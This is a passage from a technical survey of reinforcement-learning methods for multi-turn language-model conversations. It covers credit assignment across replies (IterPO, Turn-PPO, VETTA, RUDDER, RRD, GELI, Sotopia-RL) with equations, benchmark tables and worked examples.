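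Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for rating whole replies. Their upper bound on the squared error of the advantages is $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times larger for a token-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in a reply. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, that is a factor of 7.6. These are upper bounds, so the actual errors need not differ by this much.

### IterPO

ArCHer trains several networks at once, using their predictions as targets for one another. Jiang and colleagues designed IterPO (Iterative Policy Optimization) to divide the learning in a similar way with standard single-reply tools. They first posted the method in November 2025. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative RLHF* presents it as Iterative GRPO and tests it on conversations inspired by sales.

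IterPO suits a company that deploys one version of an assistant for days or weeks, then retrains it on the recorded conversations. Each round has five steps:

1. Deploy the current assistant and record complete conversations with their outcomes.
2. For every reply, calculate the return $G_t$ from that turn to the end of the conversation.
3. Train a model $\hat Q$ to predict the return from the transcript and the reply, for example by minimising $\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat Q(s_t,a_t) - G_t)^2\big]$.
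4. Have the assistant write several new replies to each transcript, score them with $\hat Q$, and update the assistant with ordinary GRPO.
5. Deploy the new assistant and start again.

The third step is the same as training a reward model on numerical ratings, except that the numbers are returns. Because the targets are observed results, a bad prediction at one turn doesn't spread to another, whereas in ArCHer it can. However, the targets are noisy, because each is a single sample of what could have happened. In the fourth step, GRPO subtracts the average score of the replies to the same transcript, so each reply's credit approximates its advantage. Every token in a reply gets the same credit, so IterPO doesn't divide credit among the words within a reply.

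### Why improving each reply is enough

The critic in IterPO predicts what will happen if the old assistant writes the rest of the conversation. In use, the new assistant writes it, so it isn't obvious that choosing replies with higher predicted returns will help. Jiang and colleagues prove that it does if the predictions are exact. Suppose that at every state $s$, the new policy $\pi'$ satisfies

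$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\big]$$

Then $V^{\pi'}(s_1) \ge V^{\pi}(s_1)$ for every opening state $s_1$. The proof uses a standard identity:

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi'}\big[Q^\pi(s_t,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q^\pi(s_t,a)\big]\Big)\Big]$$

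As in the proof for MTPO, each term is the gain from switching to the new policy at one more turn, so if no term is negative, the total can't be either. A small shift towards better replies at each point is enough, even if the new policy never finds the best one.

The condition has to hold in the conversations the new assistant has. For example, the new assistant might learn to ask more clarifying questions but handle the answers worse than the old one did. The first change adds a positive term and the second a negative one, so the new assistant could end up worse overall.

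Jiang and colleagues also bound the damage from imperfect predictions. Suppose $\hat Q$ is never wrong by more than $\epsilon_Q$, and the average predicted return of the new policy's replies is never more than $\delta$ below the best achievable. Without a penalty for drifting from the old policy, as in their experiments,

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) \;\ge\; -\frac{\delta + 2\epsilon_Q}{1-\gamma}$$

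This bound cannot guarantee an improvement, because the right side is at most zero. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a prediction error of only 0.05 allows the return to fall by 1.0, even if $\delta$ is zero. That is more than the starting assistant's average return in any of the six tasks tested. The bound is a worst case, but the evidence for IterPO therefore has to come from experiments.

### Six negotiations

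Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B to negotiate with a fixed copy of the same model. In four of the tasks, each side had preferences that the other couldn't see. In Craigslist, only the buyer had private information (a target price), and in Ultimatum, neither side had any. Failing to agree always scored zero.

| Task | What the trained model does | Reward for a valid deal |
|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | Sells an item | Sale price divided by listing price |
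| Ultimatum | Proposes how to split a sum of money | Its share divided by half the sum |
| Deal or No Deal | Divides books, hats and balls | Its points divided by half the maximum |
| CaSiNo | Divides food, water and firewood with another camper | Its points divided by half the maximum |
| Job Interview | As a recruiter, agrees on five terms of a job | Weighted score from 0 to 1 |
| Alliance | Agrees on five issues in a joint project | Its points divided by 50, or zero if below its minimum |

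In each of four rounds, the current model held 400 conversations, four for each of 100 scenarios. Training on these conversations did not require the other party. A discount factor of 0.9 per turn made quick deals score higher than slow ones on the same terms.

The next table gives average returns over three training runs, on 100 scenarios per task that Jiang and colleagues kept out of training. The myopic version is IterPO with a discount factor of zero, so it counts only the current reply's immediate reward. Multi-turn KTO labels every reply in a conversation as good if the conversation ended in agreement and bad if it didn't.

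| Task | Before training | Myopic version | Multi-turn KTO | ArCHer | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job Interview | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

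IterPO did best in five tasks, but its lead over the myopic version in Craigslist was negligible. The only reward there comes with the deal, so the myopic version learns which replies immediately close a good deal, which is probably most of what a seller needs when price is the only issue. In Deal or No Deal, it helps to find out first what the other side wants, and only a method that looks ahead can give credit to the question. IterPO scored 0.70 in that task and the myopic version 0.58, with standard errors of 0.01 and 0.06.

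The comparison with the myopic version doesn't measure how IterPO would do against turn-level labels, because a human rater might well value a question about the other side's priorities, while the myopic version gives such a question no credit.

In CaSiNo, IterPO did clearly worse than multi-turn KTO and no better than its own myopic version. Before training, only 66% of CaSiNo conversations ended in agreement, the lowest rate of the six tasks, and four rounds of IterPO raised this to about 76%. Reaching any agreement may have been the main difficulty, and KTO trains directly on whether the two sides agreed.

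With a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, IterPO scored far higher than the myopic version in Alliance (0.83 to 0.43) but slightly lower in Deal or No Deal (0.38 to 0.39). In CaSiNo it scored only 0.06, against 0.23 for KTO. The untrained model's return there was 0.02, so its conversations contained hardly any successes to learn from. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that IterPO needs a starting model that reaches enough agreements.

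The table uses the version from each method's best training round. This matters most in Alliance, where IterPO's return was 0.65 at its best round but 0.51 after the fourth, below KTO's 0.60. A company could keep its best version too, but more rounds don't reliably improve the assistant. The comparison with ArCHer needs care because Jiang and colleagues used a variant designed for recorded data, while the original results came from training that kept collecting new conversations.

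### How the trained negotiators behaved

The final deals also improved in all six tasks, so shorter conversations alone don't explain the higher returns. To see what had changed, Jiang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 compare conversations from before training with conversations from after the fourth round, using 300 pairs per task.

The Craigslist seller made 1.15 concessions per conversation instead of 1.69, and offered to split the difference in 8.7% of conversations instead of 31%. In CaSiNo, the model wrote out score calculations in 46% of conversations, down from 81%.

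In Deal or No Deal, the model learned to reveal what items were worth to it less often (57% of conversations, down from 71.3%) and to use information from its partner more often (91.3%, up from 82.7%). It also more often traded items it valued less for ones it valued more, which negotiators call logrolling. In Job Interview, the recruiter learned to concede on the point the candidate was contesting and hold firm on the rest, which it did in 79.7% of conversations, up from 52%.

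In one scenario, two models had to divide three books, a hat and two balls. Before training, they found the outline of a good trade but then repeated calculations until the conversation ran out of turns. After training, one model asked what its partner wanted and proposed to keep the books and one ball. The partner accepted, and each side got 8 of 10 possible points.

The negotiator learned these tactics from outcomes alone. But it always bargained with the same fixed model, even in the new scenarios, so some of the gains may come from learning how that model bargains. People would vary more, and they might stop trusting a negotiator that asks about their priorities and conceals its own.

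### Turn-PPO and VETTA

Other researchers have adapted PPO, which already has a critic. Li and colleagues argue that multi-turn tasks are difficult for a token-level critic because the next state adds one token within a reply but a whole message between replies. They think this pushes the critic towards predictions that average over the two situations.

Their method, Turn-PPO, predicts one value before each reply. It then estimates advantages by working backwards from the last turn:

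$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda \hat A_{t+1}$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the estimate relies on observed results. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate uses only the immediate change in predicted value. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 1$, it is the observed return minus the predicted value before the reply. Li and colleagues got good results with $\lambda = 0.9$ and $\gamma = 0.99$.

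They tested it on the simulated shop WebShop and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The table gives average rewards, and "crashed" means training collapsed.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen 3 1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen 3 1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
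| Sokoban, Qwen 2.5 3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen 2.5 7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

Li and colleagues blame the crashes partly on GRPO giving every turn equal credit. They tried removing the division by the standard deviation, removing the penalty for drift and using more varied questions, but none prevented the collapse. Token-level PPO did, so having a learned critic seems to matter more for stability than whether its values apply to tokens or replies. But the critic needs careful tuning. Its learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, and small changes could ruin training.

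Turn-PPO also ignores updates for a whole reply when the reply's probability has moved too far, whereas ordinary PPO applies this rule to each token separately. Turn-PPO's lead over token-level PPO could therefore come from this change as well as from better credit assignment.

Turn-PPO gives all the tokens in a reply the same advantage. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combine both levels. One critic network has two output layers, one that predicts a value before each reply and another that predicts a value before each token. For token $j$ of reply $k$, the credit is

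$$A_{k,j} = A_k^{\text{turn}} + \alpha\big(A_{k,j}^{\text{tok}} - \bar A_k^{\text{tok}}\big)$$

where $\bar A_k^{\text{tok}}$ is the average token advantage in the reply and $\alpha$ sets how much the tokens may differ. The differences average zero, so the reply's average credit is still $A_k^{\text{turn}}$.

Chen and colleagues set both $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ to 1 between tokens. A token's advantage is then the final return minus the predicted value before that token. The return is the same for every token in a reply, so it cancels when the average is subtracted, and only the predicted values matter. Suppose the second reply in the website conversation consists of a greeting, the wrong assumption and some instructions, all equally long. With $\alpha = 1$ and a reply advantage of $-0.5$, the credits are:

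| Part of the reply | Predicted value before it | Token difference | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting | −0.3 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| Wrong assumption | −0.3 | −0.17 | −0.67 |
| Instructions | −0.8 | +0.33 | −0.17 |

The instructions get much less blame than the assumption, as they should. The greeting gets as much blame as the assumption in this conversation, but it gets credit when it opens replies that ask about database versions. If the predictions are accurate, the greeting's blame and credit cancel out over many conversations.

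VETTA had the highest success rates on all four of its benchmarks, though often narrowly. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it completed 95.5% of simulated household tasks, compared with 94.3% for Turn-PPO, and 52.2% of science tasks, compared with 50.7%. Its lead was larger in Sokoban without intermediate rewards, 84.9% compared with 78.1%.

Chen and colleagues also varied the credit that a 1.5-billion-parameter model received on WebShop. The table gives success rates.

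| Credit used to train the model | Critic trained on both kinds of value | Critic trained on one kind |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens only | 67.4% | 44.8% |
| Replies only | 59.8% | 68.0% |
| Plain sum of both | 55.0% | Not applicable |
| Reply credit plus token differences | 72.8% | Not applicable |

Combining the two levels of credit helped, but simply adding them did worse than using either level alone with the same critic. The best version that used only reply credit came within five points of the combination. Training the critic on both kinds of value raised the token-credit result by more than 22 points and lowered the reply-credit result by about eight. The critic's training therefore matters at least as much as the formula for combining its outputs. Chen and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ by benchmark, from 0.25 to 3.

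Chen and colleagues built critics from the first layers of the pretrained model. A critic with two layers led to higher success rates than one with all 28, and cut the time spent on the critic by about 90%. None of the tasks used to test Turn-PPO or VETTA included a user who replies in conversation, so these results may not carry over to assistants.

### How value estimates fail

A critic is least reliable for replies that rarely occur in its data, and training favors the replies it overrates. Suppose eight possible replies are all worth 0.5, and the critic's predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest prediction will be about 0.64. Training makes that reply more probable even though it's no better than the others.

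Zhou and colleagues trained ArCHer on a fixed set of recorded Twenty Questions games. The direct policy update lowered the average score to $-20$, the lowest possible. A cautious version, which imitates recorded replies but gives more weight to those with higher advantages, scored $-14.1$. Plain imitation scored $-16.8$, and imitating only the best games scored $-15.4$.

IterPO has some protection against the critic's errors because it deploys the assistant after every round. If the critic overrates a reply, the assistant will use it more, the next conversations will have poor outcomes, and the new critic can correct the error. Until then, users receive the worse replies. Underrated replies don't get the same correction. If the critic wrongly predicts that clarifying questions do harm, the assistant will ask fewer of them, and the next critic will have even less evidence about their effects.

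Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the assistant to vary its style while it collects data. But then the varied assistant also writes the later replies, so the returns no longer measure how the normal assistant would continue. Varying one reply per conversation and letting the normal assistant finish would avoid this problem, but each conversation would yield only one unusual reply.

A different problem in long conversations is that a critic can predict outcomes about as well as possible and still have learned nothing about which reply is better. Suppose an assistant gives two replies equally often, and 52.5% of conversations succeed after one and 47.5% after the other. A critic that ignores the reply and always predicts 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, while a perfect critic has an error of 0.2494. GRPO uses only the differences between replies to the same transcript, so it gains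 nothing from a critic that only detects when a conversation is going badly.

The more that happens after a reply, the less of the variation in outcomes it usually accounts for. Jiang and colleagues expect their method to have more difficulty with very long or unpredictable conversations. The conversations they used had at most ten turns after the opening message, and by the fourth round most tasks averaged three to five turns. Temporal-difference learning would reduce the noise, but errors could then build up from turn to turn.

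Finally, the log may omit something the user knew, which does little harm if the assistant didn't know it either. In Craigslist, for example, the seller never sees the buyer's target price, so a critic that averages over possible buyers predicts the right quantity, though with more noise.

Information that the writer of the replies had but that is missing from the log can badly mislead a critic. Suppose human support staff can see which customers have started to cancel, and they offer refunds only to them. Of these customers, 40% stay with a refund, and 20% would stay without one. Of the other customers, 90% stay without a refund. If the transcripts don't show who was cancelling, a critic will learn that 40% of customers stay after a refund offer and 90% stay without one. An assistant trained with this critic would stop offering refunds, even though they double the share of cancelling customers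 who stay.

IterPO avoids this error if the assistant writes every reply using only what the log records. Zhang's caution about judges' labels applies to critics too, so developers should check the critics' predictions against real continuations. Jiang and colleagues propose introducing each new assistant through an A/B test, which randomly assigns users to the old version or the new one. Such a test can show that a bad critic has made the assistant worse, but not which replies the critic misjudged.

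## Splitting a conversation's score among its replies

IterPO's critic estimates how a conversation will end after a given reply. In return decomposition, developers instead train a model to estimate how much each reply contributed to the conversation's score, with the contributions adding up to that score. The user rates only the conversation as a whole, and the trained model can then score new replies as the reward model does in standard RLHF.

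Write $R(\tau)$ for the score of a finished conversation $\tau$ and $\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)$ for the share that the model gives to reply $t$. The model sees the transcript up to and including that reply, but nothing after it. Training minimises a least-squares loss over the recorded conversations:

$$L_{\text{RD}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\Big[\Big(R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big]$$

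The loss depends only on the sum of the replies' shares. In the website conversation, that sum should be $-1$, and the fit is equally good whether the blame falls on the wrong database assumption, the advice about the backup or the apology.

### Why the split is not unique

More conversations don't settle the matter, because a thousand conversations with ten replies each supply a thousand scores for ten thousand shares. The transcript also grows as the conversation goes on, so by the last reply the model can see everything. It can give the last reply the whole score and the others zero, and no other split will fit better. In fact, it can give the earlier replies any shares at all and let the last reply make up the difference:

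$$\hat r(s_T,a_T) = \hat R(\tau) - \sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\hat r(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $\hat R(\tau)$ is the best prediction of the score from the full transcript. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Long-Term Reward Redistribution via Randomized Return Decomposition*, call the problem ill-posed for a similar reason. There are far fewer scores than steps, and some solutions minimise the loss while giving the policy little guidance.

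Hiding the history from the model can make the split unique, but the split may still be wrong. Suppose the model sees only what kind of reply it is scoring. Half of all wrong assumptions about the database are harmless, and those conversations score 0. The other half break the site, the assistant apologises, and the conversation scores $-1$. To fit the harmless cases, the assumption's share has to be 0, so the apology's share has to be $-1$. This is the only split that fits every conversation, yet it gives the apology all the blame when the assumption broke the site.

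How much harm a bad split does depends on how training uses it. Suppose each reply's reward is the sum of the shares from that reply to the end. If the shares add up exactly, this sum is

$$\sum_{k=t}^{T}\hat r(s_k,a_k) = R(\tau) - \sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\hat r(s_k,a_k)$$

The subtracted part depends only on the transcript before the reply, so it acts as a baseline. Every exact split therefore gives the same average update, although some give noisier updates. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) similarly proves that redistributing the rewards within a sequence leaves the best policies unchanged as long as the total stays the same.

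If training instead rewards each reply with only its own share of the score, the split determines what the assistant learns. Giving the whole score to the last reply would then train only that reply, which is the convention that return decomposition was supposed to replace. The conversation methods described below all reward each reply with only its own share.

### RUDDER's answer

RUDDER has a network predict the final score at every step, and each step's share is the change in the prediction. The network is an LSTM (long short-term memory), an older design that reads a sequence while maintaining an internal memory. If the predictions are accurate Q-values, $\gamma = 1$ and the only reward comes at the end, a reply's share is

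$$Q^\pi(s_t,a_t) - Q^\pi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}) = A^\pi(s_t,a_t) + B_{t-1}$$

where $B_{t-1}$ is the luck term from Pan and Schölkopf's split, for the user's message just before the reply. The table applies this to the website conversation, supposing that the user's report of odd error messages raised the risk from 80% to 90% just before the ninth reply.

| Reply | Prediction after the previous reply | Prediction after this reply | Share | Part due to the reply | Part due to the user's message |
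|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, wrong assumption | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 5, competent instructions | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9, advice to make a backup | −0.8 | −0.7 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| 10, apology | −0.7 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The apology's share is negative because the user has just reported that the site is broken. Any other tenth reply would start from the same loss, so the loss doesn't affect which reply training favours. Arjona-Medina and colleagues also prove that with this split, the later shares add up to zero on average whatever the current reply is, so a reply's own share is enough to train on.

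This is the right split, but finding it requires accurate predictions at every turn, which is the same problem as training a critic. Arjona-Medina and colleagues describe another difficulty, which they call explaining away. A network can often predict the score from a late state that shows the damage, without learning which earlier action caused it. They address this by giving the network the changes between consecutive steps, such as the difference between two video game frames, and they assume that these changes are statistically independent. That assumption fails in conversation, since a user's message that the site is down depends on the earlier mistake and also reveals it.

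Adding RUDDER to PPO sped up learning in 32 of 52 Atari games and slowed it in the other 20. Final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. The clearest gains came in games with long delays between an action and its reward, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues warn that LSTMs have trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution can introduce spurious rewards.

### Favouring even splits

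Ren and colleagues take another route, which also saves computation. Their method, randomised return decomposition (RRD), picks $K$ of the $T$ steps at random, adds up their shares and multiplies by $T/K$ to estimate the total. It then minimises the squared error of that estimate. They prove that on average this equals the original loss plus a penalty:

$$L_{\text{RRD}} = L_{\text{RD}} + \mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[T^2\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big(\hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{K-1}{T-1}\Big)\Big]$$

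The variance measures how unequal the shares within a conversation are. In the website conversation, suppose the apology gets the whole $-1$ and the method samples five of the ten replies. Half of the samples include the apology and give an estimate of $-2$, while the other half give 0, so every estimate is off by 1. If each reply gets $-0.1$ instead, any five replies give an estimate of $-1$, and the penalty is zero.

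The penalty rules out the trivial solution of giving the last reply the whole score. But it would be just as large if the second reply got the whole $-1$, which is much closer to the truth.

RRD can give different replies different shares, but the model sets each share without information about how the conversation ends, so the share becomes an average over many possible endings. With $K=1$ and conversations of equal length, Ren and colleagues show that the best share for a reply is the average score of the conversations containing it, divided by $T$. When the state is the full transcript, this equals $Q^\pi(s,a)/T$, the same quantity IterPO's critic learns apart from the discount and the constant. In the website example, the second, fifth, ninth and tenth replies would get about $-0.08$, $-0.08$, $-0.07$ and $-0.10$. Comparing these shares with one another would wrongly suggest to a developer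 that the apology is the worst reply. The shares would still identify the better of two possible second replies, which is what GRPO needs.

When $K=T$, the penalty vanishes, leaving the original problem. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) therefore describes RRD as a bridge between direct decomposition and uniform redistribution.

Ren and colleagues tested RRD on simulated robots that moved for up to 1,000 steps and received one score at the end. With 64 sampled steps, RRD generally beat both RUDDER and uniform redistribution, and in most tasks it did better with the variance penalty than without it. However, the researchers had made each final score by adding up ordinary step-by-step rewards and hiding them, so a correct split existed, which may not be true of a person's rating of a conversation.

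### GELI: one rating and the listener's face

*Improving Dialogue Agents by Decomposing One Global Explicit Annotation* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) applied return decomposition to long conversations and added a hint about where the credit belongs. It used CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded video conversations between people, which average 31 minutes and contain more than 7 million words. After each conversation, participants rated how positive or negative they had felt overall on a 100-point scale, and about 77% of the ratings were 70 or above.

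The hint comes from the listener's face. A classifier judges the listener's expression after each utterance, and $f_t$ is 1 if the listener looks happy and 0 otherwise. GELI (short for global explicit, local implicit) trains a text-only reward model on both signals at once:

$$L_{\text{GELI}} = \lambda L_{\text{GE}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f_t - \hat r_\theta(s_t,a_t))^2\big]$$

$L_{\text{GE}}$ is the decomposition loss, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the losses. Lee and colleagues use RRD for the decomposition loss to keep the computation manageable. The model does not take the video as input, so it has to learn which words tend to make people smile. It can then score replies in text chats.

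The two terms have different targets. The smiles in a conversation don't sum to its rating, and a model trained only on facial expressions predicted the ratings very badly. The next table compares several reward models by their squared error in predicting the whole conversation's rating. The last column gives the difference in average reward between utterances that were followed by a happy expression and those that weren't.

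| Reward model | Squared error | Difference by expression |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts the average rating | 245 | 0 |
| Uniform redistribution | 394 | 0.008 |
| RUDDER | 286 | 0.003 |
| RRD | 172 | 0.007 |
| Facial expressions only | 1,546 | 0.256 |
| GELI (RRD plus expressions) | 177 | 0.063 |

RUDDER and uniform redistribution did worse than always guessing the average. RRD reduced the error by 30%, and GELI kept nearly all of that improvement while also separating utterances by the reaction they got. The last column favours GELI because GELI was trained on that measure. Lee and colleagues also had people read the text and judge whether each utterance would make the listener feel positive. These judgements differed by 0.087 depending on the listener's facial expression, so faces carry some information about how an utterance comes across, but not a lot.

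They then used the reward models to train Llama 2 with PPO. Crowd workers saw a dialogue history and several possible next replies, and marked every reply that fit a given description. The table covers four of the eight descriptions and gives the percentage of each model's replies that the workers marked.

| Source of the reply | Makes the user feel positive | Would talk to it again | Interesting | Makes sense |
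|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 without this training | 26.7 | 28.0 | 24.3 | 80.3 |
| Trained with RRD | 16.3 | 11.3 | 18.0 | 69.0 |
| Trained with facial expressions only | 25.3 | 26.0 | 19.3 | 90.0 |
| Trained with GELI | 44.3 | 41.7 | 38.0 | 80.7 |
| The person in the recording | 16.3 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 85.3 |

RRD had the lowest error of all the reward models, yet training with it made Llama 2 worse on all eight descriptions. This is an example of the non-uniqueness problem, since a model can account for conversation ratings fairly well and still give single replies scores that are useless for training. Lee and colleagues report that RRD's shares varied little and often settled near the average, as expected from its penalty. With a weak hint about single replies, training improved the assistant instead of harming it.

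The rating covered a whole conversation, but the crowd workers judged single replies, so nobody measured whether people felt better after half an hour with the trained model. The real people's replies got some of the lowest marks, probably because transcribed speech is full of remarks like "uh huh" that work in person but look dull on a page. The results also come from a single training run per method.

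Facial expressions only help assign credit for effects the listener notices immediately. The user in the website conversation might well smile at confident instructions that assume the wrong database version, and look annoyed when asked which version they have.

### Letting a language model do the splitting

*Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) drops the hand-made rule about smiles. It gives OpenAI's o3-mini the transcript and the final rating, and asks it to divide the rating among one speaker's utterances so that the shares add up to the total. Shares can be negative. In a second version, the prompt also describes the listener's behaviour in words, including pitch, gaze, nods and expressions. A small text-only reward model then learns to reproduce the shares, and Llama 2 trains on its scores as before.

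The reported squared error drops from GELI's 177 to about 24, probably because o3-mini knew the total and had instructions to match it. Otherwise, an error that low would mean predicting a stranger's rating to within about 5 points from text alone, when the ratings have a standard deviation of about 16. RRD's result with Llama 2 shows that a low error on the total is little evidence of a good split.

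The human evaluation is more informative, and its results are mixed. On CANDOR, crowd workers marked 25.7% of GELI's replies as making the user feel positive, compared with 25.3% for the text-only successor and 23.3% for the version with behavioural descriptions. GELI also led on emotional connection and on whether people would talk to it again, but only 87% of its replies made sense, compared with about 94% for the successors. On emotional-support conversations, however, people would talk again to the version with behavioural descriptions in 39.9% of cases, compared with 31.1% for GELI, but only 77% of its replies made sense, compared with 92% for GELI.

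So a language model can produce splits about as useful as GELI's without anyone designing a hint or, in the text-only version, recording any video. However, *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* acknowledges that small changes in the prompt's wording can change the rewards significantly. The splits are also hard to check. In one conversation from the paper, a speaker asks whether the listener has finished college. The text-only version gives the question a neutral or slightly positive share, while the version given the listener's reactions makes it clearly negative. The question may have been awkward, but only the listener could say whether it lowered the rating.

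### Sotopia-RL: a judge's score times the outcome

The best-known use of a language-model judge for this purpose gives up the requirement that the shares add up. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *SOTOPIA-RL*, trained a model for SOTOPIA, a collection of role-played social situations in which each of two characters has a private goal. GPT-4o rates how well a character achieved its goal, from 0 to 10. It also reads the finished conversation and scores how much each of that character's replies contributed, which Yu and colleagues express as a number from 0 to 1. Each reply's reward is the product

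$$r_t = G \cdot \mathcal{A}(a_t,\tau)$$

where $G$ is the outcome and $\mathcal{A}$ the judge's score for the reply. Yu and colleagues compute two further rewards in the same way, for improving the relationship and for gaining knowledge, rescale all three and average them. A reward model learns to predict the result from the transcript up to the reply, without seeing what follows. Finally, GRPO trains Qwen 2.5 7B one reply at a time.

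With GPT-4o as the partner, the trained model scored 7.17 for achieving its goal on 14 difficult scenarios and 8.31 on the full set of 90. GPT-4o in the same role scored 6.97 and 8.19. The 7.17 was the best score in the main comparison, although Yu and colleagues note that a method that reasons at length before each reply had reached 7.50. On the full set, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and another trained version of Qwen scored slightly higher, at 8.42 and 8.41. The paper also reports 7.39 on what seems to be the same test as the 7.17, so gaps of about 0.2 may be due to chance.

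To measure the effect of the credit assignment, they trained versions that differed only in how the outcome was turned into rewards. The table gives goal scores on the difficult scenarios, this time with a model trained by imitation as the partner. For the last column, they did not train the policy further. Instead, the imitation model writes several candidates for each reply, and the reward model picks one.

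| Reward for each reply | Trained with GRPO | Picking the best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 6.76 |
| The same for every reply | 5.61 | 6.79 |
| Everything to the most critical reply | 6.64 | 7.07 |
| Proportional shares that add up to the outcome | 6.74 | 7.20 |
| Outcome times the judge's score | 7.21 | 6.97 |
| The same, averaged with relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 6.85 |

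In the GRPO column, the product rule is clearly the best way to use the goal score, and adding the other two rewards helps further. But the order is different in the last column, where the proportional shares do best and the full Sotopia-RL reward beats only the uniform one. The product rule's advantage may therefore come from how GRPO uses the rewards rather than from more accurate credit.

Training with uniform rewards was worse than imitation alone, which is surprising because the reward model in this version estimates a Q-value, much as IterPO's critic does. One explanation is that the data came from only 100 scenarios, so the reward model could have learned to recognise easy scenarios but not which replies help. The paper also describes this baseline inconsistently. Every reply gets the full outcome in the main text but an equal share of it in the appendix, which would make replies in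 short conversations look better.

Training worked much better when the judge could see the finished conversation. The trained model then reached 7.81, compared with 6.69, slightly below imitation, when the judge scored each reply from the preceding conversation only. This agrees with the earlier evidence that raters do better when they can see what a reply leads to.

The gains held up with five different partner models and five different judge models, but they were smaller when people did the rating. On 28 conversations per method, GPT-4o rated the full version 0.60 points higher than the version trained on the goal reward alone, while human annotators rated it only 0.09 points higher. The full version also wrote about twice as many words per reply as the imitation model (77 to 37) and did worse at keeping its character's secrets.

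Feng and colleagues object that attributions by a language model are retrospective and lack a theoretical basis. Their own method, which uses Shapley values, scored about the same on the difficult scenarios as the 7.17 that Yu and colleagues report. In Feng and colleagues' tests, it had a clearer lead over attribution by a language model.

### Testing the product rule

Multiplying by the outcome can give a weak reply more credit than a perfect one. A reply that the judge scores at 0.3 in a conversation rated 9 gets $0.3 \times 9 = 2.7$, while a perfect reply in a conversation rated 2 gets only $1.0 \times 2 = 2.0$. If the website conversation scored 0, the advice about the backup and the wrong assumption would both get 0, however the judge scored them. The rule is therefore least informative about failed conversations, where developers most need to know which reply was at fault.

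Part of this is harmless. GRPO compares replies to the same transcript, so a good reply in one conversation doesn't compete directly with a mediocre one in another. Bad luck later in a conversation also averages out if the reward model has enough data. But if the judge consistently undervalues one kind of reply, that error doesn't average out. In the earlier example, 80% of conversations succeed after a clarifying question and 40% after an immediate answer. Let success score 10 and failure 0, and suppose the judge gives questions 0.3, because they only prepare for a solution, and answers 0.9, because they contain one. The average reward is then $8 \times 0.3 = 2.4$ for the question and $4 \times 0.9 = 3.6$ for the answer, so training would discourage the question even though it doubles the success rate. Using the outcome alone would rank the two replies correctly.

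The judge's scale also has no negative numbers, so a reply that ruins a negotiation cannot score lower than a polite greeting. It might even score higher, because the judge must rate how critical each reply was to the goal, regardless of its quality, and a disastrous reply is critical. The prompt also includes instructions to give low scores to replies that got a poor response, which should usually prevent this.

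The rescaling that comes next could remove the outcome altogether. For each of the three rewards, Yu and colleagues subtract the minimum and divide by the range:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{r_t - \min_k r_k}{\max_k r_k - \min_k r_k}$$

If $k$ runs over the replies in a single conversation, every term contains the same $G$, and as long as $G$ is positive it cancels:

$$\tilde r_t = \frac{G\,\mathcal{A}_t - G\,\mathcal{A}_{\min}}{G\,\mathcal{A}_{\max} - G\,\mathcal{A}_{\min}} = \frac{\mathcal{A}_t - \mathcal{A}_{\min}}{\mathcal{A}_{\max} - \mathcal{A}_{\min}}$$

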